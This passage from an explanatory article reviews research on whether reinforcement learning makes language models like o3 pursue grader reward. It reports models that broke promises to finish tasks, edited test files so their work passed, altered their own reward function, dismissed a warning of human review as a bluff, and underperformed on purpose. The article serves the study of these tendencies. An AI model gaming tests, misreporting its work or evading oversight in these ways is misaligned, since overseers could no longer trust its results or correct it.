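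To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, the users and the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On the three other evaluations, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training, since the original model already favored the grader. Because of that initial bias, a positive gap is weaker evidence than a change in the gap between two versions of the same model.

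### Earlier and later checkpoints of o3

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken during reinforcement learning for capabilities and before any safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint on different documents and tested the copies on 14 coding evaluations.

On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoint, whichever party opposed the grader. Gaps between users, leadership and EU law stayed flat or changed comparatively little. The gap in the grader's favour clearly grew on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises. It grew less on two other evaluations, and for some pairings the evidence was uncertain or pointed slightly the other way.

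Choosing quotation marks to please a grader is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewards completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. The model then has to promise a supervisor never to use an editing tool that it needs to finish its coding task. The next table gives the share of trials in which it broke the promise.

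| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards completion | Believes grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the model's belief about what the grader rewards multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke the promise before it saw any documents, so the documents did not make it more dishonest. But believing that the grader rewards honesty made it keep the promise far more often. A second task, in which the model faces penalties unless it falsifies regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

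Later checkpoints may simply be better at absorbing documents, or may recall them more often because they reason at greater length. Højmark and colleagues examined these and other explanations and found that none adequately accounted for the trend in coding style. The gaps between other parties also changed little, which counts against a general improvement in absorbing documents. The honesty experiment lacks that control because it set the grader only against OpenAI's leadership.

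Each result comes from one copy of the model per setting. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, using an earlier version of the method, the rates differed by at most 6 percentage points, much less than the 78-point difference. A larger uncertainty is whether training on the documents changed the models in unintended ways, since the researchers did not compare the models broadly before and after that training.

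### Models that learned to exploit tests

The same paper compares ordinary models with versions that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where they learned to edit the test files to get their solutions accepted. On short Python tasks with gpt-oss-120b, the difference in how often the two copies used list comprehensions, averaged over the three opposing parties, rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the grader's favour. This difference does not measure how often the model cheated or sought reward. For Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, it rose only from 2 to 15 points, which matches Redwood's impression that this model had developed a weaker tendency to exploit tests.

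The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models had learned something broader than that one trick. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more reinforcement learning, because the tasks rewarded cheating. The same amount of training with secure tests might have had a much smaller effect.

Exploits can also be slow to learn. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker. The researchers trained Qwen 3 models on these problems and measured hacking as the exploitable checker's reward minus a secure checker's reward. In their example run, this measure rose about five times more slowly than the reward. Deliberate exploits probably rose more slowly still, because many of the apparent hacks were genuine but faulty attempts that a weak checker accepted. A run that stopped once the reward was high would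 have contained few deliberate exploits.

The starting model affected how often fine-tuned models used exploits without being asked. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. In the terms of *Physics of RL*, the habit transferred between tasks much better in one model family than in the other, so the same training could push them towards different motives.

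A 2024 Anthropic experiment, cited by Turner, tested whether models that had learned milder exploits would then alter their own reward function. They did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials. Those models are now at least two generations out of date. The low rate also doesn't guarantee that the behavior would stay rare with further training, because a policy gradient could have reinforced the eight successful attempts if training had continued in that environment.

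### Reasoning about grading during training

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that "metagaming" became more common in o3's reasoning during the same capabilities training, on both alignment and capability evaluations. Metagaming means reasoning about scoring or oversight outside the task's scenario, such as wondering whether hidden tests will run. On alignment evaluations, the share of answers in which o3 said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning did not explain the trend, since metagaming also rose in an environment where reasoning length stayed about the same.

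Metagaming differs from reward-seeking because a model can reason about its grader and then ignore what the grader rewards. In one environment, the model considered more and more possible rewards as training went on, yet its rate of misaligned actions ended near where it began. Observed successful reward hacking also stayed very low across the training environments, so cheating was probably not the main way that reasoning about graders increased reward. Such reasoning may have helped the model work out what unclear tasks required, which would have increased reward legitimately.

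Højmark and colleagues cite similar evidence from another developer. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 reasoned about graders more as training went on, even when its written reasoning did not mention them. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader lowered its training reward. This supports one premise of Christiano's argument, that attention to the grader can earn extra reward.

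*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* uses prompts in which the user asks for a number and specifies odd or even, but a hint indicates that the opposite choice will be rewarded. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one. It did not follow the hint when the label was "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward", so it wasn't simply following any conspicuous text. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt warned that a human would review its reasoning, because it reasoned that the warning was a bluff. Such reasoning makes it hard to tell whether the model pursued reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

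The released o3 followed the hint less often than the late checkpoint, so later training can reduce the tendency or at least hide it. The effect varied by task. OpenAI found that between the late checkpoint and release, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% on the task about falsifying reports, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On a task that tempts the model to underperform deliberately, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the improvement on the first task came from better motives or from a habit of not writing such thoughts down.

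### From checkpoints to the limit of training

Comparing checkpoints from one run can show whether a tendency grew or weakened during that run. The evidence that o3 became more sensitive to the grader is fairly strong, since the trend appears in its coding style, honesty and written reasoning. This fits Christiano's expectation better than Turner's, but it is not the result that Turner said would count as a refutation. A model that breaks a promise in order to finish a task does not necessarily prefer reward to a finished task, and the late checkpoint did not have to tamper with its reward signal.

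The comparison also doesn't show which part of the training caused the change. Later checkpoints had practised on more tasks and become more capable. A second run of the same length with different tasks or more secure grading would help separate these causes, but Højmark and colleagues had only one run.

Extrapolating from checkpoints can underestimate or overestimate later reward-directed reasoning. In the earlier example, where such reasoning starts at 1% and earns an extra 0.05 per episode, it has reached only 2% at t ≈ 540, halfway to even odds. An evaluator taking 300 samples from each checkpoint could easily miss that change. The rate then rises from 12% at t ≈ 970 to 88% at t ≈ 1,190, so flat early measurements are poor evidence about later training. A rising rate can also level off, for example if task skills catch up and thinking about the grader no longer gives an advantage.

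When several motives earn exactly the same reward, even a measurement at the optimum would apply only to the run measured, because a run that started from a different pre-trained model could reach the same return with a different motive, as in Geodesic's example. *Physics of RL* proposes experiments that would address this directly. Researchers would set how often a small language model initially reasons about reward and how much that reasoning helps, then train copies on different numbers of environments. If the toy model is right, reward-focused reasoning should need more environments to take over in copies where it starts out rarer.
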